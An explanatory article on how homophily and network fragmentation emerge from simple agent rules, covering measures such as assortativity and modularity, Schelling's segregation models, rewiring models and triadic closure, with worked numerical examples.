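# How homophily and network fragmentation arise from simple local rules among agents

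## What homophily and fragmentation are and how they are measured

Homophily is the tendency of agents to have links with others who share a trait more often than would be expected by chance. Network fragmentation is the breaking of a network into pieces with no links between them. Both can arise without anyone planning them. When many agents each replace an unlike contact with a similar one, the whole network can sort into tight clusters or break apart. Which of these happens affects whether news can cross the network and whether its members can ever agree.

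A network consists of agents and the links between them. The agents may be people, firms, robots or language-model agents, which are software agents whose choices come from prompting a large language model. A link is anything that lets one agent reach another, such as a friendship, a follow on a platform or a radio connection. A trait is any attribute by which agents compare themselves, such as a label, an opinion, a position or a group tag. A cross-group link, which some papers call an "active link", joins two agents with different traits. Two ways of changing links are common in this field. Rewiring replaces one link with another, and triadic closure links two agents who have a contact in common.

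A small network of eight agents, four red and four blue, illustrates the measures. The red agents are all linked to one another, which makes six links, and the blue agents have six links among themselves in the same way. One more link, the bridge, joins a red agent to a blue one, bringing the total to 13.

### Where the idea comes from

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the word "homophily" in a 1954 essay on friendship in a mixed-race housing project in Pittsburgh. *homophily the urban history of an algorithm* (2019), an essay from the art and architecture publisher e-flux, says they concluded that friendships rest on shared values and beliefs as well as shared identity, and that they distrusted the old question of whether birds of a feather flock together. Their essay separated status homophily (similarity in traits such as race, age, sex and education) from value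 homophily (similarity in attitudes and beliefs).

In the standard review, *Birds of a Feather*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) gathered studies of marriage, friendship, advice, work and mere contact, and found homophily in all of them, with race and ethnicity as the strongest divide. The review opens with the sentence "Similarity breeds connection." Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021), in *Living In/difference; or, How to Imagine Ambivalent Networks*, object that network science has come to presume this principle. The objection has some force, because links between similar agents can accumulate even when the agents don't prefer their own kind.

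### What group sizes produce by themselves

Each agent in the example has seven possible partners, three of which share its colour. If agents picked partners at random, 3/7 of links, or 43%, would join agents of the same colour. If six agents were red and two blue, random choice would give a red agent same-colour partners 71% of the time and a blue agent only 14% of the time, so red agents would have mostly red partners even without preferring them. McPherson and colleagues call the level expected from random choice baseline homophily, and any excess over it inbreeding homophily. The excess can be very large. In a national survey of American adults, among those who named at least two people they discuss important matters with, only 8% named anyone of another race. That is less than a seventh of the diversity that random choice would have given.

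One way to express the excess is to divide the observed share of same-group links by the share expected by chance. Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, apply this ratio to friendship networks that language models generated. For the eight agents, it is 12/13 divided by 3/7, or about 2.15. Economists more often use an index that Pin and Rogers (2015), in *Stochastic network formation and homophily*, write as (H − w) / (1 − w), where H is the share of a group's contacts who belong to the group and w is the group's share of the population. The index is 0 at chance and 1 when members have contacts only among themselves. For the reds, H = 12/13 and w = 1/2, so the index is about 0.85.

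### Choice and opportunity

Homophily above the baseline does not by itself show that people prefer similar friends. People meet at schools, workplaces and clubs, and where those places are already sorted, even a person with no preference will end up with similar friends. For this reason, McPherson and colleagues warn in a footnote against equating inbreeding homophily with choice.

*Choice homophily* is the preference for similar partners, and it is hard to recover from a finished network. In *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities*, Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2024) grew artificial networks in which each newcomer picked partners with a known bias towards its own group. They compared that bias with a count of same-group and cross-group links. The count varied linearly with the bias only when the two groups were equally large and equally active. They therefore estimated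 the bias using a null model, a randomised version of a network that shows whether a measured pattern exceeds chance. The model keeps the number of link ends in each group fixed and counts all the ways of pairing them. They then chose the bias that made the observed number of cross-group links most likely. This recovered the true bias well in the artificial networks. But the null model allows any link end to pair with any other, so friendships that form because people meet in places already sorted by group would still be counted as preference.

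Comparing many settings helps with that problem. *Opportunity and choice in social networks* (2008) examines how homophily changes with a group's share of the population. It treats homophily among very small minorities as a sign of biased meeting, because a member of a tiny minority who met people at random would hardly ever meet another member. Pin and Rogers report that a comparison across American high schools found both biased meeting and biased choice, in proportions that differed between ethnic groups.

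There is a further complication, which is easy to miss. Eminente, Omodei and Starnini (2026), in *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks*, simulated a school of 60 students in which nobody cared about race. Students did care about gender: for any two students, a tie was 24 times as likely if they shared a gender. Women made up 92% of the Black students and 16% of the White students. Cross-race ties fell to 23% of all ties, against 49% by chance, purely because gender and race overlapped. The same confusion turns up in real data. In friendship networks from school classes in four European countries, leaving sex out of the model inflated the estimated preference over migration background, and more so where the two traits overlapped more. (Linked agents can also grow alike by influencing each other, which a record of links rarely separates from homophily.)

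### Assortativity: how far links join like with like

For a whole network the usual measure is the assortativity coefficient, which the physicist Mark Newman set out in *Mixing patterns in networks* (2003). Let S be the share of links that join agents with the same trait. Let C be the share that would do so if each group kept its link ends but the ends paired up at random. Then

r = (S − C) / (1 − C)

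For links without a direction, C is the sum of the squares of the groups' shares of link ends. Reds and blues each hold half of the ends in the example, so C = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. With S = 12/13, the coefficient comes to 0.85. Without the bridge S is 1, and so is r. (The earlier chance figure was 3/7, because it ruled out links from an agent to itself. The formula for C does not, and the difference only matters in very small networks.)

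An r of 0 means that agents mix at chance level, and an r of 1 means that no links cross groups. When every link crosses groups, r is negative, but it reaches −1 only if C is 1/2, as with two equal groups. With many groups, random mixing already pairs mostly unlike agents, so the lowest possible r is closer to 0. Newman obtained an r of 0.621 for race among heterosexual partners in a 1992 San Francisco study, and called that value strongly assortative.

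The assortativity coefficient, r, describes links and can mislead when read as a measure of how agents behave. In *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, Karimi and Oliveira (2022) held agents' bias towards their own group fixed at 0.8 and shrank the minority, and the coefficient fell from 0.6 towards 0. It was also exactly 0 when a minority strongly preferred its own members and the majority equally strongly preferred the minority, because the two tendencies cancel. On the coding platform GitHub, where women are 6% of the network, the coefficient for gender is 0.04, but it rises to about 0.15 after the correction for group size that Karimi and Oliveira propose. Two networks with unequal groups are therefore hard to compare on r alone.

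### Modularity: how strongly a network clusters

A community is a set of agents with dense links among themselves and sparse links to the rest. Few links between two sets are not enough to make them communities, as Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006), points out: there must be fewer than chance would give. Modularity measures this. In the form that Newman and Girvan gave it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2004), it is the share of links inside communities minus the share expected by chance:

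Q = S − C

S and C are defined as above, but for communities instead of traits. For the eight agents, Q = S − C = 12/13 − 1/2, or about 0.42. Removing the bridge raises Q to 0.5, the maximum for two equal communities, because Q cannot exceed 1 − C. Assortativity is the same quantity, S − C, divided by 1 − C.

When the eight-agent network splits in two, its modularity Q rises only from 0.42 to 0.5, which looks like slightly sharper clustering. No threshold on Q separates split networks from connected ones. For example, ten groups of four, each fully linked inside and joined in a ring by ten single links, have a modularity of 0.76, far above the split network's 0.5, even though every agent can still reach every other. Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong community structure typically have values of 0.3 to 0.7, and both versions of the eight-agent network fall in that range.

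Modularity can also mislead because researchers often do not know the communities beforehand and let an algorithm search for the division with the highest Q. Such a search nearly always finds a division that scores above chance. For example, suppose the eight agents sit around a table, reds in seats 1 to 4 and blues in seats 5 to 8. Each agent is linked to both neighbours and to the agent opposite, and one more link joins seats 1 and 6. There are again 13 links, six within a colour and seven across. Divided by colour, this network has a modularity of −0.04, about what chance gives. But dividing it into seats 1, 2, 5 and 6 and the other four gives 0.19, although the links were placed without regard to colour. *Fast and accurate determination of modularity and its effect size* (2014) therefore compares the highest modularity of a network with the highest modularity of random networks that have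 the same number of links on average.

### Components and path length

Fragmentation needs a different kind of measure. A component is a set of agents who can all reach one another along links and can reach nobody else. A network is fragmented when it is split into several components. The simplest measures are the number of components and the share of agents in the largest one. In the eight-agent network, removing the bridge increases the number of components from one to two and reduces the largest component's share from all of the agents to half.

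A network's components need not divide along traits. If a network consisted of two separate groups of four, each with two reds and two blues all linked to one another, its assortativity would be −0.33. A network can also fragment without homophily because it has too few links, so a few stray pieces in a sparse network are no evidence that agents avoid those unlike themselves. Pin and Rogers give the classic thresholds for networks whose links form at random. Among 1,000 agents, one component containing a sizeable part of the network appears once agents average more than about one link each, but connecting everybody takes an average of about seven. At an average of three links, about 50 of the 1,000 would have none.

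Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, and its mean over all pairs is a common measure of how quickly something can spread. In the eight-agent network the mean is 1.86. Removing the bridge lowers it to 1, although no two agents have become closer. This happens because researchers usually leave out pairs with no route between them, a convention Newman describes in *The structure and function of complex networks* (2003), and here that excludes 16 of the 28 pairs. He suggests the harmonic mean instead, which averages the reciprocals of the distances and then inverts the result. A pair with no route adds zero to that average, so removing the bridge raises the typical distance from 1.47 to 2.33.

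### Three outcomes

Local rules can leave a network in one of three states. In a mixed network, like the eight agents around the table, cross-group links are about as common as they would be if links formed at random. In a network of connected communities, links are dense inside each group and at least one route runs between groups. A network can also split into disconnected components, with no route between them.

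| | Mixed network | Connected communities | Disconnected components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-colour links | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 12 |
| Assortativity by colour | −0.08 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Modularity by colour | −0.04 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| Number of components | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share in largest component | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Mean path length, reachable pairs | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean path length | 1.37 | 1.47 | 2.33 |

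The states differ in global integration, the degree to which agents in different groups can reach and influence one another. Integration between separate components is zero, regardless of how each is connected internally. Integration between connected communities depends on the number of cross-group links and how much passes along them. If there is only one such link, everything that passes between the communities must go through the two agents it connects. Theorists draw phase diagrams to show which settings of a rule lead to which state, but modularity cannot locate the boundary between the second and third states.

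A network can also change from one state to another. In the early 1970s Wayne Zachary recorded the friendships in a karate club at an American university, and shortly afterwards a dispute split the club in two. Newman later applied a modularity method to these friendships, and the two communities it returned matched the two factions exactly.

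## Models in which traits are fixed and agents change partners

A network can become sorted by trait when agents change their partners, their traits, or both. Models that hold traits fixed isolate the effect of changing partners, because agents cannot become more like their contacts. This assumption suits traits that change slowly or never, such as ethnicity or the specification of a device.

### Schelling's line and checkerboard

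The best-known model of this kind is about where people live. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, lined up 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order. Each agent's neighbours are the four agents on either side (fewer near the ends), and each agent wants at least half of them to be of its own kind. Dissatisfied agents take turns, from left to right, to move to the nearest place that meets this demand. The starting line is well mixed, with 39 runs of like agents, none longer than five. With + for a star, the first twelve agents look like this before and after the first move:

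```
before: 0+000++0+00+
after:  0000++0++00+
```

The + in second place has five neighbours, only one of them a +. It moves right past six agents and stops where four of its eight neighbours are +. At the start 26 of the 70 agents are dissatisfied. Every move also alters the neighbourhoods that the mover leaves and joins, which unsettles some contented agents and satisfies some discontented ones. After two rounds everyone is content, and the whole line consists of only six runs:

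```
00000000+++++++++++++++0000000000+++++++++++++++0000000000000000++++++
```

(Schelling did this by hand, and his final line has one + too many.) No agent required more than half of its neighbours to be of its own kind, yet 81.5% of neighbours now are, and 30 agents have no neighbour of the other kind. Strict alternation of + and 0 would also have satisfied nearly every agent. The moves do not lead there, because dissatisfied agents move to places where their own kind is already common. Their arrival makes those places more attractive to their own kind and drives out some of the others.

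The checkerboard version works the same way in two dimensions. Schelling scattered 138 pieces of two kinds over a board of 13 by 16 squares. An agent's neighbours are the pieces on the eight surrounding squares, and a dissatisfied agent moves to the nearest empty square that meets its demand. When every agent demanded that at least half its neighbours be of its own kind, the share of like neighbours rose from about 50% to just over 80%, and about 40% of agents ended up with no neighbour of the other kind. When Schelling started from the same arrangement but made the moves in a different order, two-thirds of agents ended up with no neighbour of the other kind.

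Segregation rises sharply with the share of like neighbours that agents demand. When agents wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, they ended up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. When they wanted half or more, the ratio was at least four to one. Schelling attributes this increase to three compounding effects of a higher demand. More agents are dissatisfied at the outset, each mover settles among more of its own kind, and each move leaves more of the previously content agents dissatisfied.

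Segregation does not require dislike of the other group either. In another run, agents wanted three of the eight surrounding squares to hold their own kind and did not care who occupied the rest. Over 75% of their neighbours still ended up the same kind as them. An observer who saw only the final board could not tell these agents from ones who insisted on being in the majority.

### The dispute over thresholds

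Schelling's agents leave when 49% of their neighbours are of their own kind, but are as content with 51% as with 100%. Bruch and Mare (2006), in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, objected that the result depended on this sharp threshold. In their simulations, high segregation appeared only under threshold preferences. It largely disappeared when agents responded gradually to changes in the racial mix, as survey answers about hypothetical neighbourhoods suggested real people do.

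Their explanation relied on agents sometimes moving to a place they like less. Under gradual preferences, one such move makes an area slightly more attractive to the newcomer's group and slightly less attractive to the residents. This makes another such move more likely, so the mixing is self-reinforcing. Under threshold preferences, a single newcomer does not change how attractive the area is to anyone, unless the area is right at the threshold.

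Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, rebuilt the model and got different results. In it, an agent picks place j with a probability proportional to

e^(β F(xⱼ))

where xⱼ is the share of the agent's own group around that place and F turns this share into attractiveness. For threshold preferences, F is 1 when the share is at least half and 0 otherwise. For gradual preferences, F is simply the share. The number β sets the weight of preference against chance. At β = 0 agents choose at random, and at very high β they always take the best place available.

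Bruch and Mare reported results mainly for β = 1, where chance has a large effect on agents' choices. If half the empty places are satisfactory, an agent with threshold preferences still picks an unsatisfactory one 27% of the time. Van de Rijt and colleagues confirmed that gradual preferences produce integration at β = 1, but found that at β = 2 and above, both gradual and threshold preferences produced segregation.

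A stripped-down version with two neighbourhoods shows why 2 is the turning point. Let m be the share of one group that lives in the first neighbourhood, with the other group as its mirror image. Under gradual preferences the share in the next round is

e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(β(1−m)))

If m exceeds one half by a small amount, the excess in the next round is about β/2 times as large. The excess therefore shrinks when β is below 2, returning the neighbourhoods to an even mix, and grows when β is above 2. At β = 3, each group settles with 93% of its members in its own neighbourhood.

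Bruch and Mare replied in *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), acknowledging an error in their computer code. They accepted that gradual preferences lead to segregation when they are strong enough, and that preferences measured in a Detroit survey are consistent with high segregation. They maintained that the shape of preferences still matters. Below about β = 5, threshold preferences produce more segregation than gradual ones. Above that value, both produce high segregation, but gradual preferences produce it faster. Van de Rijt and colleagues had found more segregation under strong gradual preferences than under thresholds, but Bruch and Mare showed that the gap closes if the simulation runs for more than a million steps.

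The two sides also disagreed about agents who want a mixed neighbourhood. Van de Rijt and colleagues found that such agents segregate if they respond to small changes and rarely make mistakes. Bruch and Mare replied that the segregation came from an unusual preference curve, in which only an exact 50–50 mix is fully satisfactory and a surplus of one's own group is better than an equal deficit. A single arrival upsets that exact balance. In the Detroit survey, at least 85% of Black respondents were willing to live in neighbourhoods anywhere from 29% to 86% white. When Bruch and Mare gave both groups the preferences of the Black respondents, segregation was about 0.1 on an index that runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete separation.

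Schelling's conclusion holds without the sharp threshold if preferences are strong relative to chance. Mixed neighbourhoods last when agents find a wide range of mixtures about equally acceptable.

### From neighbourhoods to links

Groups that separate on a crowded board still touch along a border. Networks don't have this spatial constraint, so agents can drop the last link between two groups. Agents can also replace one contact at a time, whereas a household that moves on a board changes all its neighbours at once.

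For decades researchers studied Schelling's model mainly by simulation, and American Scientist (2013) noted how little anyone had proved about it. A network version was easier to analyse. In *Emergence of segregation in evolving social networks*, Henry, Prałat and Zhang (2011) gave each agent a fixed position on a scale, with distances between agents running from 0 to 1. At each step one link is drawn at random, and the two agents it joins cut it with probability p times the distance between them, where p is the strength of their aversion to unlike partners. If they cut it, one of the two, picked by a coin flip, links to an agent drawn at random from the whole population, regardless of similarity.

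For the proof, Henry and colleagues rounded every distance up to one of K equally spaced values: 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1. Even the most similar pair therefore has some chance of parting. Positions are spread evenly, so a random new link is equally likely to have any of the K lengths. All lengths gain links at the same rate, but a link of length i/K disappears at a rate proportional to i. Gains and losses balance when the number of links of each length is proportional to 1/i. The share of links with length i/K is then

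(1/i) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

With K = 4, the shares are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, from the shortest links to the longest. A random network has 25% of each.

Henry and colleagues proved that the shares converge to these values from any starting network and for any p above 0, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of links grows. The aversion p affects only the speed of convergence. They conclude that even a very slight bias against dissimilar partners eventually produces a segregated network.

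However, p multiplies every cutting probability, including the one for similar pairs, so the most distant pairs are K times as likely to part as the closest ones whether p is 1 or 0.05. The theorem therefore covers aversion that acts slowly, not aversion that is weak compared with the ordinary turnover of contacts. It also does not imply that the network splits. With K = 100, the formula still gives about 14% of links spanning at least half the scale, compared with about half of links in a random network. Evenly spread traits produce a lattice-like network in which each agent's contacts are similar to it, but groups blend into one another instead of forming clear communities.

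### Two groups and the role of turnover

The importance of turnover is easiest to see with two groups of equal size. Suppose agents drop cross-group links at rate p and same-group links at rate q, and replace every lost link with a link to a random agent. Let x be the share of links that cross groups. Per unit of time, agents drop px of the cross-group links and q(1 − x) of the same-group links, both as shares of all links. Half of the replacements cross groups. The share therefore changes at the rate

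dx/dt = −px + ½[px + q(1 − x)] = ½[q(1 − x) − px]

It stops changing when q(1 − x) = px, which gives

x = q / (p + q)

Only the ratio of the two rates matters for the final share. The assortativity coefficient comes to (p − q) / (p + q).

| Rate of dropping cross-group links | Final cross-group share | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for same-group links | 50% | 0 |
| 10% higher | 48% | 0.05 |
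| Twice as high | 33% | 0.33 |
| Ten times as high | 9% | 0.82 |
| Any rate above 0, if agents never drop same-group links | 0% | 1 |

In the last row, q = 0, so the equation becomes dx/dt = −px/2 and the cross-group share keeps shrinking towards zero. If agents drop 1% of cross-group links per round, the share halves about every 139 rounds and falls from 50% to 1% in roughly 780. At 0.1% per round, it takes ten times as long. In a finite network, the last cross-group link eventually disappears. None can return because agents no longer drop any links, so the two groups remain in separate components.

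Even a slight aversion to unlike partners eventually separates unlike agents completely if links between similar agents never break. If those links also break and are replaced, a slight aversion has only a slight effect. For example, if agents are 10% more likely to drop an unlike contact than a similar one, the resulting network is hard to distinguish from a random one. Claims that tiny biases split networks therefore depend on whether the model lets links between similar agents break.

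This result also assumes that replacements are equally likely to fall within or across groups. If a random replacement instead crosses groups with probability c, the same reasoning gives a cross-group share of x = cq / (cq + (1 − c)p). With many small groups, c is close to 1, so the aversion must be far stronger to bring that share down.

### Biased dropping and biased reconnecting

In the models above, agents choose new partners without regard to trait. In the model of *Structural transitions induced by adaptive rewiring in networks with fixed states* (Cárdenas-Sabando, Cosenza and González-Avella, 2026), traits can bias both which partner an agent drops and which new one it chooses. The model uses a scheme from *General coevolution of topology and dynamics in networks* (Herrera, Cosenza and colleagues, 2011), in which agents change their traits as well as their partners. Agents also change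 their traits in most of the related models that the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) covers.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the rule. The number d is the tendency to drop a partner with the same trait, and 1 − d is the tendency to drop one with a different trait. The number r is the tendency to connect to an agent with the same trait, and 1 − r is the tendency to connect to one with a different trait. Strong homophily means a low d and a high r. The algorithm repeats three steps:

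1. Pick a random agent that has at least one link.
2. Break its link to a neighbour, with probability d if the two share a trait and 1 − d if they do not.
3. Link the agent to someone who is not yet a neighbour, with probability r for an agent with the same trait and 1 − r for one with a different trait.

The total number of links stays constant, so each broken link leads to a new one. Let ρ be the share of cross-group links. A same-group link turns into a cross-group link when the agent drops it and then connects to an unlike agent, which has probability d(1 − r). A cross-group link turns into a same-group link with probability r(1 − d). The expected change in the number of cross-group links per update is therefore

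d(1 − r)(1 − ρ) − r(1 − d)ρ

Setting this to zero gives the share at which the network settles:

ρ* = d(1 − r) / (d + r − 2dr)

This is a mean-field result, which means that it treats every link as if it had the same average surroundings. Rearranging it makes the roles of d and r clearer:

ρ* / (1 − ρ*) = [d / (1 − d)] × [(1 − r) / r]

The odds that a link crosses groups are the product of one factor for dropping and one for connecting. If r = 0.5, the share is simply d, which matches the two-group result q/(p + q) when d stands for q/(p + q). If either d = 0 or r = 1, the product is zero and no cross-group links remain, whatever the other number is. (The corners d = r = 0 and d = r = 1 are exceptions. There agents replace each link with another of the same kind, and the share never changes.)

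For a network of 6,400 links, the size that Cárdenas-Sabando and colleagues simulated, the formula gives:

| d | r | Cross-group share | Cross-group links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 94% | about 6,020 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 3,200 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 31% | about 1,970 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.9% | about 376 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2% | about 78 |

Cárdenas-Sabando and colleagues report that their simulation results stay within 10% of the formula. The match is closest when d = r and at the extremes of homophily and its opposite, heterophily.

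### Random, community and fragmented phases

Cárdenas-Sabando and colleagues used simulations to check whether the network stayed connected, which the cross-group share does not show directly. They distributed 320 traits among 3,200 agents, about ten agents per trait, with an average of four links per agent. Every run began from a random network, and they averaged 100 runs for each setting of d and r.

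The measure of connected communities is the product of two quantities, ΔQ and Sₘ. ΔQ is the modularity of the final network minus that of the random network at the start. The subtraction removes the modularity that a search for communities finds even in a random network. Sₘ is the share of agents in the largest component. Both quantities are needed because modularity alone does not distinguish connected communities from separate components, and the size of the largest component alone does not distinguish them from a random network.

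If modularity rises by 0.4 and the network is still in one piece, the product is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If modularity rises by the same amount but the network has broken into components of ten agents each, Sₘ is 10/3,200 and the product is about 0.001. If the network is connected but modularity has not risen, the product is 0 × 1 = 0. The product is therefore clearly above zero only when the network has formed communities that are still connected to each other.

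| Phase | ΔQ | Sₘ | ΔQ × Sₘ | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 0 | about 1 | about 0 | Mostly where r is no higher than d |
| Community | above 0 | about 1 | above 0 | r higher than d, but short of the extremes |
| Fragmented | above 0 | about 0 | about 0 | Close to d = 0 or r = 1 |

The product works here because the network has hundreds of small groups. If a network of two equal groups split completely, the largest component would still hold half the agents, so the product would be half of ΔQ and could be mistaken for community structure. Counting components directly is safer when there are few groups.

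The formula predicts that an infinitely large network fragments only when d is exactly 0 or r is exactly 1. The simulated networks broke apart somewhat before d or r reached these values. Cárdenas-Sabando and colleagues attribute this to chance fluctuations that remove the last cross-group links. Counting the links suggests a further reason. Joining 320 single-trait groups into one network takes at least 319 cross-group links, or about 5% of the 6,400 links. At d = 0.1 and r = 0.9, the formula gives about 78 cross-group links, which can join at most 79 groups, so the network must be in many pieces even though some links still cross between groups. The boundary of the fragmented phase therefore depends on the number of groups and links as well as on d and r.

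Cárdenas-Sabando and colleagues expect the community phase to disappear as the number of agents per trait approaches one, because agents then have no similar partners to form a community with. If some traits are more common than others, they expect all three phases to remain, but with the boundaries in different places.

### What "neutral" means with hundreds of traits

Cárdenas-Sabando and colleagues describe d = r = 0.5 as random rewiring that ignores traits, and Herrera and colleagues had earlier interpreted 0.5 the same way. This is right for two groups of equal size. *How does homophily shape the topology of a dynamic network?* (Li, Mobilia and colleagues, 2021) studies two fixed groups whose members add links when they have too few and cut them when they have too many. To add a link, an agent considers a random stranger and accepts with probability (1 + J)/2 if the stranger belongs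 to its own group and (1 − J)/2 otherwise. For cutting, the two probabilities are swapped. When the groups are equal in size, the cross-group share of links settles at 1/2 − J/(1 + J²), which is the d–r formula with d = (1 − J)/2 and r = (1 + J)/2. Simulations with 1,000 agents agreed closely. At J = 0, half the links cross groups, as expected by chance.

The "neutral" point, d = r = 0.5, is strongly homophilic by the usual definition. If agents chose partners at random among 320 equally common traits, a partner would have a different trait 319 times out of 320, so 99.7% of links would cross groups. At d = r = 0.5, both the formula and the simulations give 50%. Links between agents with the same trait are then 160 times as common as they would be by chance, and the assortativity coefficient is about 0.5.

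The reason lies in how the agent finds its new partner. To end up with half of all links inside groups, it must first decide, as if by flipping a coin, whether to look for someone of its own trait or of another, and only then pick a partner of that kind. The coin gives the ten or so agents who share its trait the same chance as the other 3,200 or so put together. A different procedure would draw a candidate at random and then accept or refuse. González-Avella, Cosenza and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence and persistence of communities in coevolutionary networks*, used it in a version where traits change as well. With fixed traits, drawing the candidate first multiplies the odds of a cross-group link by 319, and the same values of d and r lead to very different networks:

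| d | r | Cross-group share if agents choose the kind first | Cross-group share if agents draw a candidate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.9% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2% | 80% |

The two procedures are equivalent for two equal groups, so Li and colleagues could draw a candidate first and still get the same formula.

The finding that communities need only moderate homophily depends on measuring homophily against a coin flip between "same" and "different". Measured against random choice of partners, the homophily is extreme. On the line d = 1 − r, links would be as mixed as they are by chance only near d = 0.95 and r = 0.05, well inside the region that the phase diagram treats as heterophily. Even at d = 0.8 and r = 0.2, same-trait links are about 19 times as common as by chance. The "random" phase is therefore one in which modularity has not risen noticeably,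 though agents may still take traits into account.

Which procedure is more realistic depends on how agents meet. Someone who searches a directory by profession or language can easily find the few others who match, so a model in which agents first choose the kind of partner fits this case well. When there are hundreds of traits, someone who relies on chance encounters will rarely meet a match, and a mild preference will have little effect. The same distinction matters for language-model agents that pick partners by trait, since their list of candidates may or may not be a random sample.

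### Agents who also want to reach everyone

All the rules so far compare traits and ignore the rest of the network. *Network Creation with Homophilic Agents* (Bullinger, Lenzner and Melnichenko, 2023) studies agents who also want short paths to everybody. In one of its two models, each agent tries to minimize its total distance to all other agents, measured in links, plus a penalty for each link it has. The penalty per link is between α and 2α, and it falls as the agent gains more contacts of its own type. Both agents must agree to a new link, but either can end it. A network is stable when nobody gains by ending a link and no two agents would both gain by adding one.

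When the link cost α is very low, everyone links to everyone. When α is just below 1 and there are two types, the members of the smaller group all link to one another, and each has exactly one contact in the larger group, whom no one else in the smaller group links to. Two groups of 50 then have 2,450 links within groups and 50 between them, so 2% of links cross groups, compared with about half if agents chose partners at random.

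Each agent keeps its one outside contact because dropping it would lengthen a path by two steps, while the link's penalty is equivalent to less than two. Adding another outside contact would shorten a path by only one step, and the penalty for that link is slightly greater than one step. Measured by the share of cross-group links, this network is about as segregated as one about to fragment in the d–r model. Yet every agent is at most two steps from every other, because the cross-group links are spread evenly across the members of both groups.

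## Models in which agents meet partners through existing contacts

An agent's links depend on both whom it prefers and whom it meets. In most of the models above, an agent can choose a new partner from the whole population. But people often meet new contacts through existing ones, which leads to triadic closure. The candidates an agent meets then depend on the links that already exist, so if the network is slightly sorted, the candidates will be too.

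Suppose there are two groups of equal size and 70% of each agent's contacts belong to the agent's own group. A contact's contact belongs to the agent's group if both steps stay within groups (0.7 × 0.7) or both cross between them (0.3 × 0.3), which adds up to 58%. A contact's contact is therefore more likely to share the agent's group than a stranger is (50%), but less likely than a direct contact is (70%). The assortativity coefficient over two steps is the square of its value over one step, so 0.4 becomes 0.16. Theorists have used this fact to argue both that triadic closure sorts networks and that it mixes them.

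### How closure amplifies a preference

Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues (2018), in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*, built a model with two fixed groups that repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random agent. With probability c its candidate is a contact of a contact, and otherwise anyone in the network.
2. The agent accepts the candidate with probability s if they share a group and 1 − s if they do not.
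3. If it accepts, it drops one of its old links at random.

Take s = 0.7 and c = 0.8, and start from a mixed network with equal groups. Half of the candidates are from the agent's own group, so 70% of accepted links are too. Once these links have replaced the old ones, contacts' contacts are 58% own-group, and the whole pool of candidates is 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 50% = 56.4% own-group. The agents' preference is the same as before, but it now works on a tilted pool:

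(0.7 × 0.564) / (0.7 × 0.564 + 0.3 × 0.436) = 75%

Another full turnover of links brings the share to 78%, and it settles at about 83%. In general, the own-group share of contacts, T, settles where

T / (1 − T) = [s / (1 − s)] × [g / (1 − g)]

with g = c(T² + (1 − T)²) + (1 − c)/2 as the own-group share of candidates. For equal groups this gives:

| Preference s | No candidates through contacts | 40% through contacts | 80% through contacts |
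|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 61% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 74% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 86% | 95% |

Closure increases homophily only a little when agents slightly prefer similar partners, because the square of a small bias is close to zero. The increase is much larger when the preference is moderate. With no preference (s = 0.5), any existing homophily fades as long as some candidates come from outside the agent's circle.

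Asikainen and colleagues find that if agents meet only through contacts, even a moderate preference for their own group splits the network into disconnected groups. For two equal groups whose shares of within-group ties stay equal to each other, the threshold preference from the formula is s = 2/3. The split is permanent because no agent has a contact of a contact in the other group.

Heavy closure can also make the two groups' positions in the network unequal. At c = 0.9 and preferences between 0.56 and 0.70, one of two equal groups becomes a core that links almost entirely to itself, while members of the other group link mostly to the core despite preferring their own group. They keep meeting core members because most paths through their contacts lead to the core. Chance can decide which group becomes the core. The core forms slowly, whereas amplification takes only a few replacements per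 link, so an observer may see two ordinary communities long before one starts to dominate. For some settings, the final state also depends on the starting network, and lowering agents' preferences later may not undo the sorting.

Amplification makes it even harder to infer preferences from a finished network. When Asikainen and colleagues fitted the model to links between American political blogs in 2005, they estimated s at about 0.9 if no links came from closure and about 0.67 if all of them did. The true value is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the links alone.

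### When search through contacts mixes the groups

*Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (Bramoullé, Currarini and colleagues, 2012) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, agents arrive one at a time and never drop a link. A newcomer first links to agents it meets at random, with a bias towards its own group. It then links to some of those agents' contacts, chosen without regard to group.

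The main result is that as an agent ages, the mix of groups among the links it receives from later arrivals approaches the mix in the population. Random meetings become a smaller source of new links because the agent is one of ever more candidates, while each link it receives gives newcomers another path to it. Links formed through these paths are less biased than direct ones, for the reason given above, so the agent's contacts become more varied and lead still more varied newcomers to it.

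Suppose there are two equal groups, and each newcomer forms two links through random meetings, 70% of which are with its own group, and eight through contacts. On average, 70% of an agent's earliest incoming links come from its own group. This share falls to 61% by the time the agent has received ten links and to 54% after a hundred. The network as a whole never becomes fully mixed, because every newcomer starts with biased meetings, and in the long run 56% of all links are within groups.

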